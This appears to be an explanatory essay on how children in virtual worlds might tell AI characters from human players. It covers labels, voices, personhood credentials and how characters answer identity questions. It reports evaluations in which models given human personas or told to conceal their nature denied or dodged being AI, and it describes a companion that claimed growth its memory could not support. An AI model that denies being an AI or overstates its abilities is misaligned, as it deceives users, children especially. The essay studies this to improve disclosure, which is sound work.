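*A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* (Knorr, Bremer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adults could recognise an artificial partner by movement alone, without speech. In VR, participants mirrored the movements of a partner controlled by either a person or a neural network trained on human motion. Both used a standard avatar that gave no hint of which it was. Participants identified the partner correctly about 74% of the time. They mistook the network for a person in 26.9% of its trials and a person for the network in 25.8%. The network moved more slowly than people and lagged further behind when following. Participants were less likely to notice it the more they concentrated on the task instead of the partner, so a child absorbed in a game may also miss it.

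People also disagree about what a movement or pause means. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, had 24 adults interview virtual people in VR, then watch recordings and explain who they thought was in control. Some of their explanations pointed in opposite directions:

| Cue | Taken as a sign of a human | Taken as a sign of a computer |
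|---|---|---|
| Small or subtle movements | 11 participants | 4 participants |
| A wave in greeting | 10 | 5 |
| A pause before answering | 19, if the figure seemed to be thinking | 13, if nothing explained the pause |

The participants' existing beliefs affected how they read these cues. Before each interview, an experimenter truthfully told them whether a person or a computer would be in control at the start. In two of the four interviews, control switched partway through. The participants' judgements mostly followed what they had been told, and the researchers found no evidence that the switch changed them. One participant who believed a person was in control said this belief may have made the delays seem like thinking. The computer-controlled parts were recordings of the same experimenter's voice and movements, so the switch was harder to notice than a switch to an AI model might be.

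Appearance can also lead people to mistake a human-operated character for an AI. In *React to This (RTT)*, Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) told 20 adults that six animated characters on a screen were autonomous, though a person operated all of them. Nine believed it, and eight suspected that a person was behind at least one. The human-looking character drew the most suspicion, and the banana character drew none. A child might similarly mistake a player dressed as Peely, Fortnite's banana character, for an AI.

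In games where the main activity is fighting, players may have even fewer clues. PUBG: Battlegrounds has mixed unlabelled AI opponents into some matches since 2020. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026), players knew some opponents were AI but couldn't tell which. In *Bot or not*, players of another online action game didn't notice when bots trained on player behaviour replaced people who had disconnected, though they noticed bots that followed simpler rules.

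### Why most suspicions would fall on people

How often a child's suspicions are right depends on how many AI characters are around, as well as on her skill. In an invented example, a child in a virtual world meets 5 unmarked AI characters and 95 people's avatars. She correctly suspects 80% of the AI characters and wrongly suspects 20% of the people.

She therefore catches 4 of the 5 AIs but also suspects 19 of the 95 people, so 19 of her 23 suspicions (83%) are wrong. She is right in 80 of her 100 judgements. If she had assumed that everybody was a person, she would have been right in 95 but missed every AI.

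With the same skill, her results change as AI characters become more common:

| AI characters among 100 figures | AIs she catches | People she wrongly suspects | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The listeners in Müller and Choong's study wrongly suspected 35.9% of real voices. At their rates, a child in the world with 5 AIs would catch 3 or 4 of them and suspect about 34 people, so roughly nine in ten of her suspicions would be wrong. However, about half the voices those listeners heard were fake. Someone who expected fewer fakes would probably suspect fewer people but also miss more AIs.

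In DoppelBot, 79.3% of the pupils' accusations were right, so this figure belongs in the last column of the table. Three of the five possible targets in the game were AI, so a child in an ordinary virtual world might not be right as often.

Some of the people a child wrongly suspects of being AI will be other children. One DoppelBot pupil voted out two humans in his or her first round, one of them for "talking like an AI". In that game, a classmate voted out by mistake missed a few minutes of play. In a shared world, others could ignore or insult a child who writes carefully or pauses before speaking, because they think the child is an AI.

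## Kinds of identity signal and how each can fail

If the platform marked its AI characters, Mia wouldn't have to guess from Robin's voice what it is, and players would have less reason to accuse each other. An identity signal is anything that somebody puts into a virtual world to tell others what kind of controller a figure has. A pause before each answer that comes from slow computing is only a cue, but it would be a signal if the platform added it so that players could recognise AI characters. Biologists draw a similar line. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* notes that cues, by definition, did not evolve to convey information.

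A cue can disappear when the technology improves. A signal lasts as long as somebody maintains it, but people can fake it or leave it out.

### What keeps a signal honest

Signalling theory, which began in economics and biology in the 1970s, is about why some signals are reliable and others aren't. Donath (2007) applies it to life online in *Signals in Social Supernets*. Her rule is that a signal is reliable when faking it would leave the faker worse off.

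Some signals meet this condition by their nature. Only a strong person can lift a 500-pound weight, so lifting one is good evidence of strength. Donath calls these assessment signals. Others, which she calls conventional signals, depend on agreement. Anyone can buy a siren and put it on a car, and anyone can type 24 or 62 as their age. The siren still means something because society punishes people who misuse it. Donath (2007) points out in *Signaling Identity* that a police badge is also reliable because of the penalty for impersonating an officer, not because of the badge's price.

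Almost every identity signal in a virtual world is conventional, because software can draw any body and produce any sound. The pupils who asked their AI doubles about the colour of the wall were using something closer to an assessment signal, because only someone in the room could see the wall. Donath describes a social network for high-school students, Sconex, that asked new members a similar question about the lockers on the third floor.

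As an inequality, the rule is that faking a signal doesn't pay when *C* + *pF* > *B*, where *B* is the gain from faking, *C* is its cost, *p* is the probability of being caught and *F* is the loss if caught. Suppose, for example, that a builder expects to earn an extra $50 by removing the label from an AI character, which costs nothing. If a ban would cost the builder $1,000, removing the label doesn't pay when the chance of detection is above 5%. But if the culprit is instead a player with a free account that takes a dollar's worth of time to replace, even certain detection won't deter them.

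As Donath explains, a community can only punish a deceiver whom it can recognise, remember and tell others about, which is hard online because names are easy to replace. Labels should therefore be more reliable on AI characters that a known builder has published than on avatars that anonymous players have secretly connected to a language model.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* uses a mathematical model to show that honest signals need not burden the sender and can even benefit them, contrary to what biologists long thought. A small icon above Robin's head could therefore be reliable, provided that using it to deceive would leave the cheater worse off.

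### Six signals and five tests

To be useful to children, a signal has to be noticeable during play and clear to a child who can't read. It also has to last for the whole encounter, be hard to forge or remove, and fit the fiction. If it doesn't fit the fiction, builders and players will want to get rid of it.

| Signal | Noticed during play | Clear to a non-reader | Present throughout | Hard to forge or remove | Fits the fiction |
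|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | No | Only if spoken | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Lasting name label | Often | Only with a symbol she has learned | While the figure is in view | If the platform draws it | Mostly |
| Reserved body or colour | Yes | Once she has learned it | While the figure is in view | If players can't use it | Often not |
| Artificial voice | Probably | Perhaps | Whenever the figure speaks | Only for voices the platform supplies | Often not |
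| Machine-readable provenance | No | No | If it survives processing | Partly | Yes |
| Certification of humans | A missing badge is easy to overlook | Only with a symbol she has learned | While the figure is in view | Hard to forge, easy to lend | Yes |

These ratings are judgements. None of the works on signals discussed here tested one with children, although others may have. The closest is *Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children* (Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos, 2022), for which four experts rated 69 questions from a European checklist for trustworthy AI. One question was whether users learn that they are dealing with an AI rather than a human. It belongs to a group of questions on communication, which received the second-highest risk score for children of the 19 groups (5.63 out of 9). The score shows that the experts thought the matter important,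 but it doesn't show which signal a six-year-old would understand.

**A notice at the start** is the easiest signal to provide, but also the easiest to miss. Mia's brother may have clicked it away when he opened the account a year ago. Even if Mia had read it, she would have learned that the world contains AI characters, not that Robin is one. A character could instead introduce itself aloud, as some telephone services do. This would help children who can't read, but a child who joins while Robin is already talking to others would miss the introduction.

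**A lasting label** avoids that problem by staying above the figure's head. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) warns that how well such indicators work depends on where they are placed, that people stop noticing them over time, and that some users don't know to look for them. Mia will spend much of the game looking at planks and nails while Robin talks behind her. The letters "AI" also mean nothing to a child who can't read, and she could easily misread an icon. For example, she might think a speech bubble means only that the figure can talk.

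The platform itself would have to display the label and keep its symbol out of player names. Otherwise a person could call himself "Robin (AI)". Several of the Israeli children who chatted with Sagi and Reut felt free to experiment with an AI, trying out messages they wouldn't risk with classmates, so an adult posing as an AI might hear things that a child would not tell a stranger.

**A reserved body or colour** is harder to overlook. If every AI character were a robot, or had a blue outline, a four-year-old could learn the rule. It only works if players can't use the same appearance, and in Fortnite they can. Reserving Peely, the banana character, for AI would mean taking the skin away from players who already have it. Reserving an outline would be less disruptive, but it would need a pattern as well as a colour so that colour-blind children could recognise it. It would also look out of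 place in some settings, such as on shopkeepers in a medieval village.

**An artificial voice** works even when the child isn't looking. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, a February 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AIs use a ring modulator, which multiplies the voice by a steady low tone to give it a buzzing flutter. They suggest a tone of 30 to 80 hertz (cycles per second) at a strength of at least 20%. The effect is simple enough to add during live speech, works in any language and should be recognisable within a second. People already associate the sound with robots because film-makers used it for robot voices.

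That association may be weaker for Mia, who has grown up with smart speakers that sound fairly natural. Several commenters on the essay said its sample clips reminded them of a bad connection, and one with imperfect hearing found the stronger clip almost too garbled to understand. In voice chat, where bad connections are common, Mia might think that Robin has one, or that a real child with a bad connection is an AI.

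Schneier and Raghavan concede that scammers won't comply, but they expect most AI speech to come from large companies that could comply. For example, Epic could in principle alter the voice of every AI character in Fortnite at once, because all the voices come from ElevenLabs. Builders might object that a buzzing voice makes a character less convincing, such as a fortune teller who grew up in the desert.

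**Machine-readable provenance** is software-readable information about where speech or an image came from. It might be a watermark hidden in the sound or signed data sent with it. Mia wouldn't hear or see it, so her headset would have to read it and show her an icon. According to Gausen and colleagues, watermarks have to survive compression and format conversion. They also say that provenance tools need infrastructure shared between companies and can't yet give reliable answers during a live conversation.

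The platform doesn't need a watermark to identify Robin, because its own servers run the character. A watermark would be more useful for AI voices from outside, such as one a player feeds into the microphone, but only if whoever made the voice had included one.

Every signal in the table except the last, human certification, depends on the platform or the character's builder to keep it in place. Gausen and colleagues therefore argue that AI models should also say that they are AI when a user asks, whatever the screen shows.

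### Eighteen labels for twenty characters

Labels can mislead even when every label is true. In a hypothetical world with 20 AI characters and 80 people's avatars, the platform has labelled 18 of the AI characters. Of the 82 figures without a label, 2 are AI.

Before labels, Mia would have been right to think that any figure had a 20% chance of being AI. Now an unlabelled figure has a 2 in 82 chance, or 2.4%. If she understands the system, the labels will make her about eight times less suspicious of the two AI characters that have no label.

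Her own judgement also becomes less useful. If she still notices 80% of AI characters and wrongly suspects 20% of people, as in the earlier example, she would on average correctly suspect 1.6 AIs and wrongly suspect 16 people among the unlabelled figures. Only 9% of her suspicions would be right, compared with half if there were no labels. A sensible child would soon stop suspecting unlabelled figures.

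Labels still reduce Mia's errors. With no labels and the same skill, she would miss 4 of the 20 AI characters and wrongly suspect 16 people. If she relied on labels alone, she would miss 2 and suspect nobody. Missing those 2 hardly matters if they are shopkeepers left unlabelled by a software fault. But the unlabelled characters may well belong to somebody who wants children to take them for other children, and the 18 accurate labels make that deception easier.

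The owner of a siren wants people to believe its signal, but the owner of an AI character would often rather not admit that it is an AI. Leaving off the label is therefore a bigger danger than forging it. A platform can reduce the damage by being careful about what it promises. In this world it could truthfully say "We label the AI characters we run", but "anyone without a label is a person" would be false and would mislead children about the two figures that matter most.

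### Certifying the people instead

One way around this is to mark the humans. People who want others to believe they're human have a reason to cooperate, so the system doesn't rely on the honesty of anyone hiding an AI. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this approach. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that shows its holder is a person without revealing which person.

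An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. The check involves something physical at some point, such as a visit or a passport, because an AI can't turn up in person. The holder's phone can then use a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential. The website sees a pseudonym that works only there. Even if the issuer and several websites pool their records, they can't use the credential to follow the holder from one site to another.

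The argument for credentials is strongest where cues such as voice are least reliable. Better AI voices make detection harder, but they don't help an AI obtain a passport or break the cryptography. Credentials also help enforce bans, because a website can refuse a banned user's credential next time, so opening a new account is no longer enough to escape the ban. This raises *F*, the penalty for being caught, in the inequality above. Certifying people could therefore make labels on AI characters more reliable too.

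Adler and colleagues also borrow a result from economics. If honest parties can easily prove something, a party that stays silent starts to look dishonest. They apply this to AI assistants whose owners won't verify themselves, but it holds for players too. In the world with 80 people and 20 AI characters, suppose 72 of the people have a badge. Of the 28 figures without one, 20 (71%) are AI. Mia would have good reason to be wary of all 28, so she would wrongly suspect the 8 who are people.

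Gamers can already get such a badge. Razer (2025), which makes gaming equipment, announced a partnership with World, an identity project from a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It cited a survey in which 87% of US gamers wanted to know whether they were competing against bots. Razer's *Your SSO Proof of Human for the AI Gaming Era* promises a "human badge" to players who verify themselves. Razer's *Proof of Human Verification FAQs* say that players can verify with an iris scan, taken by a device called an Orb, or with an identity document that has a chip. Razer learns which method the player used but receives no personal data from World. Each person can verify only one account, the check is optional, and World pays Razer a referral fee.

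A badge is only as reliable as the check behind it. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World also offers a weaker selfie check, and that each company decides which level to require. Two games could therefore show similar badges backed by very different evidence.

#### Privacy, exclusion and children without documents

Critics worry that people will have to hand over an iris scan or a passport to prove they are human. The cryptography protects what people do after they enroll, but they still have to trust the issuer during enrollment. Kenya's data protection authority found that World's parent company had scanned people's irises without the required risk assessment, and that paying them in cryptocurrency undermined their consent. The company has since deleted the data, according to Biometric Update's *World's iris biometrics scans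 launch in one country, undone in another*. Adler and colleagues reply that credentials don't have to use biometrics and that people should be able to choose between several issuers. They also admit that credentials won't stop websites from tracking people in other ways.

The objection that credentials exclude people is harder to answer. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that services should use credentials for optional extras instead of basic access. They add that doing nothing may also exclude people, because everyone may start to distrust strangers if nobody can tell AIs from humans. But even if a badge is optional, once most players have one, they will probably treat the rest with suspicion.

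The existing system does not work for children. World registers only people aged 18 or over, according to Biometric Update, so no child can legitimately get its badge. If 73% of the 80 people in the invented world were minors, as among Roblox's age-checked users, 22 adults could have a badge, but neither the 58 children nor the 20 AI characters would have one. The badge would not help Mia tell Robin from a girl at her school. It would also show which players are adults, so an adult looking for children could look for players without it.

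Another issuer could accept children. A school might vouch for its pupils, although that would leave out children who aren't in school. Collecting body measurements from children can bring legal trouble. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks* reports that World faced action in Chile over minors' biometrics. A parent could vouch for a child without any scan, but the badge would then be only as reliable as the parent.

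If Mia's brother had verified his account, a badge would still appear above her head whenever she played on it. The badge would be right about her being human only by luck, because it describes the person who verified the account, not the one wearing the headset.

### Costumes, voice changers and borrowed avatars

Most of these signals depend on a figure having one controller throughout. Problems arise when the figure's appearance does not match its controller, or when the controller changes.

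Suppose a ten-year-old boy buys a robot costume for his avatar. Another child who has learned that robots are AI may order him about or ignore him when he says he's upset. The platform could stop selling robot costumes, or it could teach children to identify AI characters by a mark that no costume can cover or copy.

Voice changers cause the same confusion with sound. An actor voiced the Daleks, the robotic villains of the 1960s television series *Doctor Who*, by speaking through a ring modulator set to around 30 hertz, as Schneier and Raghavan point out. A child with a voice changer could do this at home. An adult could also use one to sound like a child, and a label reading "person" would still be accurate. The label only shows that a human is in control, but a child might take it to mean that the person is her age, or safe.

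An AI that speaks for an absent player is a harder case, because the account and avatar both belong to a real person. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then lets an AI run it. They acknowledge that a service may have trouble noticing this, and suggest looking for signs such as round-the-clock activity. The one-per-person limit would stop a deceiver from running a thousand such profiles, but it does little for a child who confides in one of them.

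A credential can also show that there is a real person behind an AI. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World now offers tools for verifying AI agents. These could help banks prevent fraud, but players in a children's game could easily misread "verified by a human" above an avatar as "human".

An AI can change what an avatar says even while the player is present. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, an early VR prototype in which a person speaks and moves an avatar's arms while an AI alters the avatar's words. One program turns the person's speech into text, a language model edits or extends it, and another program reads the result aloud in a copy of the person's voice. The researchers plan an experiment in which the AI sometimes argues for the opposite of the speaker's conclusion. The system currently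 takes about 11.6 seconds to produce an answer, which gives it away, but the researchers are working to shorten the delay.

Neither "person" nor "AI" fully describes an avatar like this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems may need to record which words came from the user and which from the AI. They're mainly concerned that users will lose track of what they said themselves, but a platform could also use the record to label the avatar for everyone else. The label might show one symbol for a person, another for an AI and a third for a person whose words an AI is changing. Young children may find three symbols hard to learn. A simpler rule would be to show the AI symbol whenever an AI is choosing any of the words, so that a child doesn't mistake an AI's words for a friend's.

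That rule requires the platform to know when an AI takes over. It can know this if it supplies the AI, but not if a player runs the software on their own computer and sends only the resulting audio. In that case, the platform can't guarantee that a person is speaking, even if the account is certified.

The reverse can happen to Robin. Suppose Mia tells Robin that somebody at home is hurting her, and a trained staff member takes over the character to help. Robin keeps its name, outfit and AI label. Mia may not notice the change, just as the adults in the earlier VR interviews gave no clear sign of noticing when control switched. She may keep telling Robin things because she thinks no person is listening.

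The platform could change the label at the handover, but a small symbol is easy to miss during a conversation. It would probably be clearer for Robin to step aside and the staff member to arrive as a separate figure with a different name and voice, because even a child who can't read can see that somebody new has come in.

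## How an AI character should answer "Are you real?"

Mia can still ask Robin what it is if it has no label or she doesn't understand the label. In March 2026 Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed "disclosure by design", under which an AI says that it is an AI whenever somebody directly asks, and may otherwise stay in its role. They want developers to build this into the model, because a company that uses the model could leave off a label but would find it harder to remove behaviour the model learned in training.

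### Questions about identity and questions about role

An identity query asks directly whether the speaker is a human or an AI. A role query asks about a part that the AI might be playing, such as a starship captain or a maths tutor. Gausen and colleagues argue that an AI can be a maths tutor and still be an AI, so it may answer "yes" to a role query. It can't truthfully be both an AI and a human, so an identity query always needs a plain answer. Their full scheme has six groups of questions:

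| Kind of question | Example | Must the AI say what it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity query | "Are you human?" | Yes |
| Reality test during role-play | "You're still an AI, right?" | Yes, stepping out of the role |
| Pressure to deny being an AI | A demand that it "admit" to being human | Yes |
| Role query | "Are you the captain of the starship?" | No |
| Question that implies a human life | "What was your childhood like?" | No |
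| Unrelated question | "Do you like robots?" | No |

They also sort the answers into three classes. In an explicit disclosure, the AI clearly says it is an AI. In an ambiguous response, it dodges the question, as one model did by calling it "kinda deep for me". In a non-disclosure, it claims to be human or denies being an AI. Only explicit disclosure counts as a success. This strict standard suits children, because a child like Mia could easily take a joke or a dodge as a "yes".

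### How often models told the truth

Gausen and colleagues tested six models in text and also tested two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, in voice. They put 20 versions of the identity query to each model under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, for 7,000 text answers per model. Five sets described a plain assistant. The other 30 gave the model a short or long version of a human persona, and some of these also told it to stay in character or to hide that it was an AI.

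As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though EVI did so much less often. Giving them a persona with only a name, age and sex lowered the disclosure rate below 50% for most of them. Longer persona descriptions and instructions to stay in character generally lowered it further. When told to hide that they were AI, the models almost never disclosed it in text, and adding a reminder to disclose when asked did not reliably raise the rate again.

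The personas are the worrying part for games because builders have to write one for every character. The builder of Fortnite's fortune teller, for example, may not want to deceive anyone and still end up with a character that is less likely to admit it is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found a similar effect when models explained where their expertise came from. They mentioned being an AI in more than 99% of answers when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2% when they had one.

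Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *RealityTest* (2026) covered 17 text models and 6 speech models, some from early 2026, and used questions that adults from 49 countries had written or spoken. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. In the companionship and role-play scenarios, the closest to a game, the rate was about 61%.

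Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 disclosed that it was an AI 86% of the time and the older GPT-4o 13%, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so only 23% of the time in text and 13% in speech. Epic has used other Google models for Fortnite's characters. *RealityTest* also found that the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the best performer, disclosed only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. All the people asking were adults, so the results don't show how these models would respond to a nine-year-old's wording.

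It is also unclear whether an AI is more likely to disclose that it is an AI in speech or in text. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech in the earlier evaluation, but all four models that *RealityTest* tried both ways disclosed slightly less often in speech. *RealityTest* used different questions for speech and text, which may explain some of the gap.

### What a child means by "real"

A young child who asks an AI character "Are you real?" may be asking something other than whether it is a person or an AI. In *Is it real?*, Bunce and Harris (2014) distinguish existence (does this character live in our world?) from authenticity (is this the genuine one, or an imitation?). In their earlier study of everyday speech, when children aged 4 to 7 used the word "real", they were talking about authenticity 63% of the time and existence 29% of the time. One child reported having seen "the real Darth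 Vader".

For the 2014 experiment they showed children and adults photographs of television characters, such as Bob the Builder, and of people dressed up as them. They asked about both meanings, and scored the answers from 0 to 4, where guessing would give 2:

| Average age | "Is this the real Bob the Builder?" | "Does this Bob the Builder live in the real world?" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years 1 month | 3.21 | 1.51 |
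| 5 years 3 months | 3.03 | 2.55 |
| Adults | 3.48 | 3.85 |

The youngest group did worse than guessing on the second question, mainly because they often answered it as if it were the first. They said that the cartoon Bob lived in the real world and that the man in the costume didn't.

A five-year-old who asks Fortnite's Darth Vader whether he is real may want to know if he is the proper Vader or another player wearing the outfit. "Yes" would answer that question, but she might also take it to mean that Vader is alive. "No" could be worse, because she might wrongly conclude that he is a person in a costume. The character should therefore avoid the word "real" and say that a computer is talking, not a person, which is true whichever question she meant.

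Utah requires disclosure in ordinary consumer dealings when somebody makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. A company could argue that "Are you real?" is too ambiguous to trigger this requirement.

### When a child asks "Are you a kid?"

Gausen and colleagues classify "Are you a child?" as a role query, alongside "Are you a woman?". An AI character that plays a nine-year-old could therefore say yes.

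There are decent reasons to allow this. Children's stories often have child characters, and a character in a pretend school is of little use if it refuses to be a pupil. Practice chats like the one with Sagi and Reut also need characters about the child's age. The AI doubles in DoppelBot posed as pupils too, but Schumacher and colleagues designed the game to reveal everybody's identity at the end.

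In both cases the children knew that AI was involved before any character claimed to be a child, but Mia doesn't know this. The figures around her are mostly people, many of them children, so "Are you a kid?" is an ordinary factual question for nearly everyone she could ask. If Robin says yes, Mia will reasonably conclude that Robin is human, because a child is a young human. The argument against claiming to be human therefore applies equally to claiming to be a child. Mia may then tell Robin things that she would only tell another child, or suggest that they meet.

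Claiming to be a child would create another problem, whatever Robin's intentions. Adults who want to harm children also claim to be children. If friendly strangers routinely say "I'm nine too" when they aren't, children learn to accept a claim they ought to treat with some caution.

Under the scheme, a role query can become a reality test if the user makes clear that she wants the truth, but this relies on the child to find the right words. Where real children are present, it would be better to make the character responsible for clarity. It could still play a child inside a story that everyone knows is a story, and say "in our game I'm nine". If the child may not know that the character is an AI, it should treat "Are you a kid?" as an identity query. Some players would hear a sentence of disclosure they didn't need, but that is less harmful than a wrong "yes" that leaves a child believing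 she has met another child.

### When a child asks "Are you my friend?"

This question is common enough to plan for. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), children aged 7 to 9 designed an AI version of a toy they owned and then talked to it. Of the 68 children whose messages were analysed, 24 tested how the toy felt about them, with questions such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you want to be best friends?". They asked even though they had set up the AI themselves and so knew what it was.

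Under the proposal, "Are you my friend?" is a role query, much like its example "Are you my girlfriend?" That has some merit, because a child who calls a character her friend may mean only that they play together, and a lecture on the nature of friendship would be unkind. Answering "yes" becomes a problem when the character also makes claims about its inner life or memory, such as saying that it missed her yesterday.

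Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, show that such claims can be unfounded. They ran an AI companion called Lita, with the persona of a child in the later years of primary school, among nine adult colleagues for about a month. Lita described itself as changing and growing through its conversations. When the researchers checked the records, they found that a software fault had stopped two of its three memory systems from building anything up over time. Only one of the nine participants agreed that Lita was changing in this way, but none of them had a means of checking, and a child who wants a friend may be readier to believe it.

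An AI character should claim only abilities it has. In Fortnite, which clears conversations after each round, "I'll remember you" would be false.

### Five steps from doubt to understanding

Disclosure on request protects Mia only if she doubts that Robin is a person and asks, Robin understands the question and answers truthfully, and Mia understands the answer.

Doubt is the weakest step, because Robin looks and talks like the other players and Mia has no particular reason to wonder whether Robin is real. Gausen and colleagues concede that their proposal can't directly help people who never think to ask. They argue that it still makes deception harder, since an impostor must either risk being asked or work to suppress the answer.

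Even a suspicious child may not ask outright. The adults in *RealityTest* were told to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but only 31% of their responses asked directly. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. Mia might likewise hold back because it would be rude to ask a girl from another school whether she is a robot. She might ask about Robin's age or school instead. Jayathilake and Ma describe such getting-acquainted questions as one way children check a chatbot's "social reality". Under the proposal, though, Robin could invent a school without breaking any rule, and that answer would wrongly suggest to Mia that Robin is human.

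Robin could also fail to recognise the question. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 use commercial AI toys that would switch off only at the words "go to sleep". One boy tried "go to bed" and several other versions, and complained afterwards that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A language model should handle rephrasing better than a toy that needs a fixed command, but it can't answer a question that the microphone garbled or another player talked over.

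The evaluations show that whether the character answers truthfully depends on the model and the persona. Even a true answer has to be worded so that a child can understand it. A five-year-old may learn nothing from "I am a large language model", even if it is accurate. Mia would probably understand "AI", since most of the Scottish children of about her age classed smart speakers as AI, but she would have to connect the word with a figure that looks like a child.

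Mia ends up knowing only if she doubts, asks, is understood, gets the truth and grasps it, so her chance of knowing is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. With the adult figures of 31% for asking directly and 61% for a true answer, and invented figures of 50% for doubting, 90% for being understood and 80% for grasping, that chance is about 7%. A perfectly truthful model would raise it only to 11%. If the world also taught children that some figures are AI and that it is fine to ask, and this raised doubting to 90% and asking to 80%, the chance would be 52%. These numbers are only illustrative, and Mia could ask more than once, but this example suggests that making models honest won't achieve much unless children also learn to ask.

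A platform could avoid two of the steps with a button that shows who or what controls a figure. For characters the platform runs, the answer would come from the platform's records, so a bad microphone or a persona couldn't interfere with it. Gausen and colleagues considered a spoken equivalent, a fixed phrase that always makes an AI disclose that it is an AI. They rejected it partly because inexperienced users wouldn't know the phrase and partly because deceivers could train a model to ignore it.

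### Whether the answer spoils the story

Builders may object that a medieval gatekeeper who says he is a language model spoils the fiction. The objection has some force, because players choose these worlds in order to pretend. The problem is worse in a shared world, where one child's question can interrupt the game for everyone within earshot.

The usual reply is that a character can answer and then carry on. It says it is an AI only when somebody asks, so players who don't want to know can avoid hearing it in their own conversations. Children can also move in and out of pretence fairly well from about the age of three. When a toy studied by Dangol and colleagues said that it couldn't draw, a boy wrote this down as a fact about the toy and said he wished it could. This is weak evidence, because he already knew it was a toy, and learning that a toy can't draw is a smaller surprise than learning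 that a playmate isn't a person.

How the character resumes may matter more than whether it resumes. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, 36 of the 58 clashes between what children expected and what the toy did were about continuity, such as the toy getting its own name wrong. In 34 of those, the children tried to correct the toy, for example by telling it "Your name is Will". A child might also mistake a sudden change of voice and manner for an error. Robin should keep its name, its voice and its place in the treehouse, and change only what it says about itself.

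Staying in the fiction while answering is riskier. If a child asks an elf whether it is human, "No, I'm an elf" is true in the story but doesn't tell her whether she is talking to a person or a computer. The elf can add that it is voiced by a computer and then return to the story. This seems a small interruption, and the case for it is strong when the player may be a child.

### Sample answers

The answers below are illustrations for a character like Robin. Nobody has tested them with children.

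| Question | To a five-year-old | To a twelve-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you real?" | "I'm a computer talking. I'm not a person. Shall we put the roof on?" | "I'm an AI. No person is playing me, and a computer makes up what I say. Want to keep building?" |
| "Are you a kid?" | "No, I'm a computer. I just look like a kid in this game." | "No, I'm an AI. My character looks like a kid, but there isn't one behind it." |
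| "Are you my friend?" | "I'm a computer, so I'm not a friend like a person is. But we can build together now." | "I'm an AI, so not in the way a person could be. We can still build this, but I won't remember it next time." |

The answers for the five-year-old avoid the words "AI" and "real". They say what Robin isn't as well as what it is, because a small child may not know that being a computer rules out being a person. The twelve-year-old gets a little more detail about how Robin works. The remark about memory belongs in that answer only if it is true of that world, and "no person is playing me" would have to be removed if a staff member could take over the character.

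## What changes when a child is told that a character is AI

Suppose Mia asks Robin whether it is a kid, Robin says that it is a computer, and she understands. She now knows that a computer controls Robin. Her parents might also want this answer to make her trust Robin less or grow less attached to it. A safety team might care mostly about what she does next, such as whether she gives Robin her address or copies a dare it describes.

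Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee the others. Mia could fully understand that Robin is AI and still adore it, or she could distrust it and still go along with its ideas because the game is fun. After a disclosure, researchers have mostly asked children what they believe and feel, and have rarely watched what they do.

### Fourteen interruptions about a robot

Much of the foundational research used robots in Dutch primary schools. There, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) tested 144 children aged 8 and 9 for *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times.

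She explained to half the children, chosen at random, what the robot lacked. When Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, she said that robots don't have favourite things. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way and pointed out that it carried on anyway. The other children heard remarks of about the same length on unrelated topics, such as how many colours there are, and Nao said the same things to both groups.

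Afterwards the children rated statements about Nao from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The last column of the table gives the effect size, the share of the total variation in scores that is associated with a child's group.

| What the children rated | Unrelated remarks | Explanations | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao can think, choose and feel | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
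| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (may be chance) |

The children's answers changed most on what the experimenter had just talked about. The statement "Nao can think for itself" is close to the opposite of what she had told them, so some children may simply have repeated what she said. Questions about whether Nao was fake, like a machine or a kind of person also showed a large effect (54%), but she had called Nao a machine too. On a nine-point line from human to machine, even the children who had heard all 14 explanations gave Nao an average of 6.00, slightly to the machine side of the middle.

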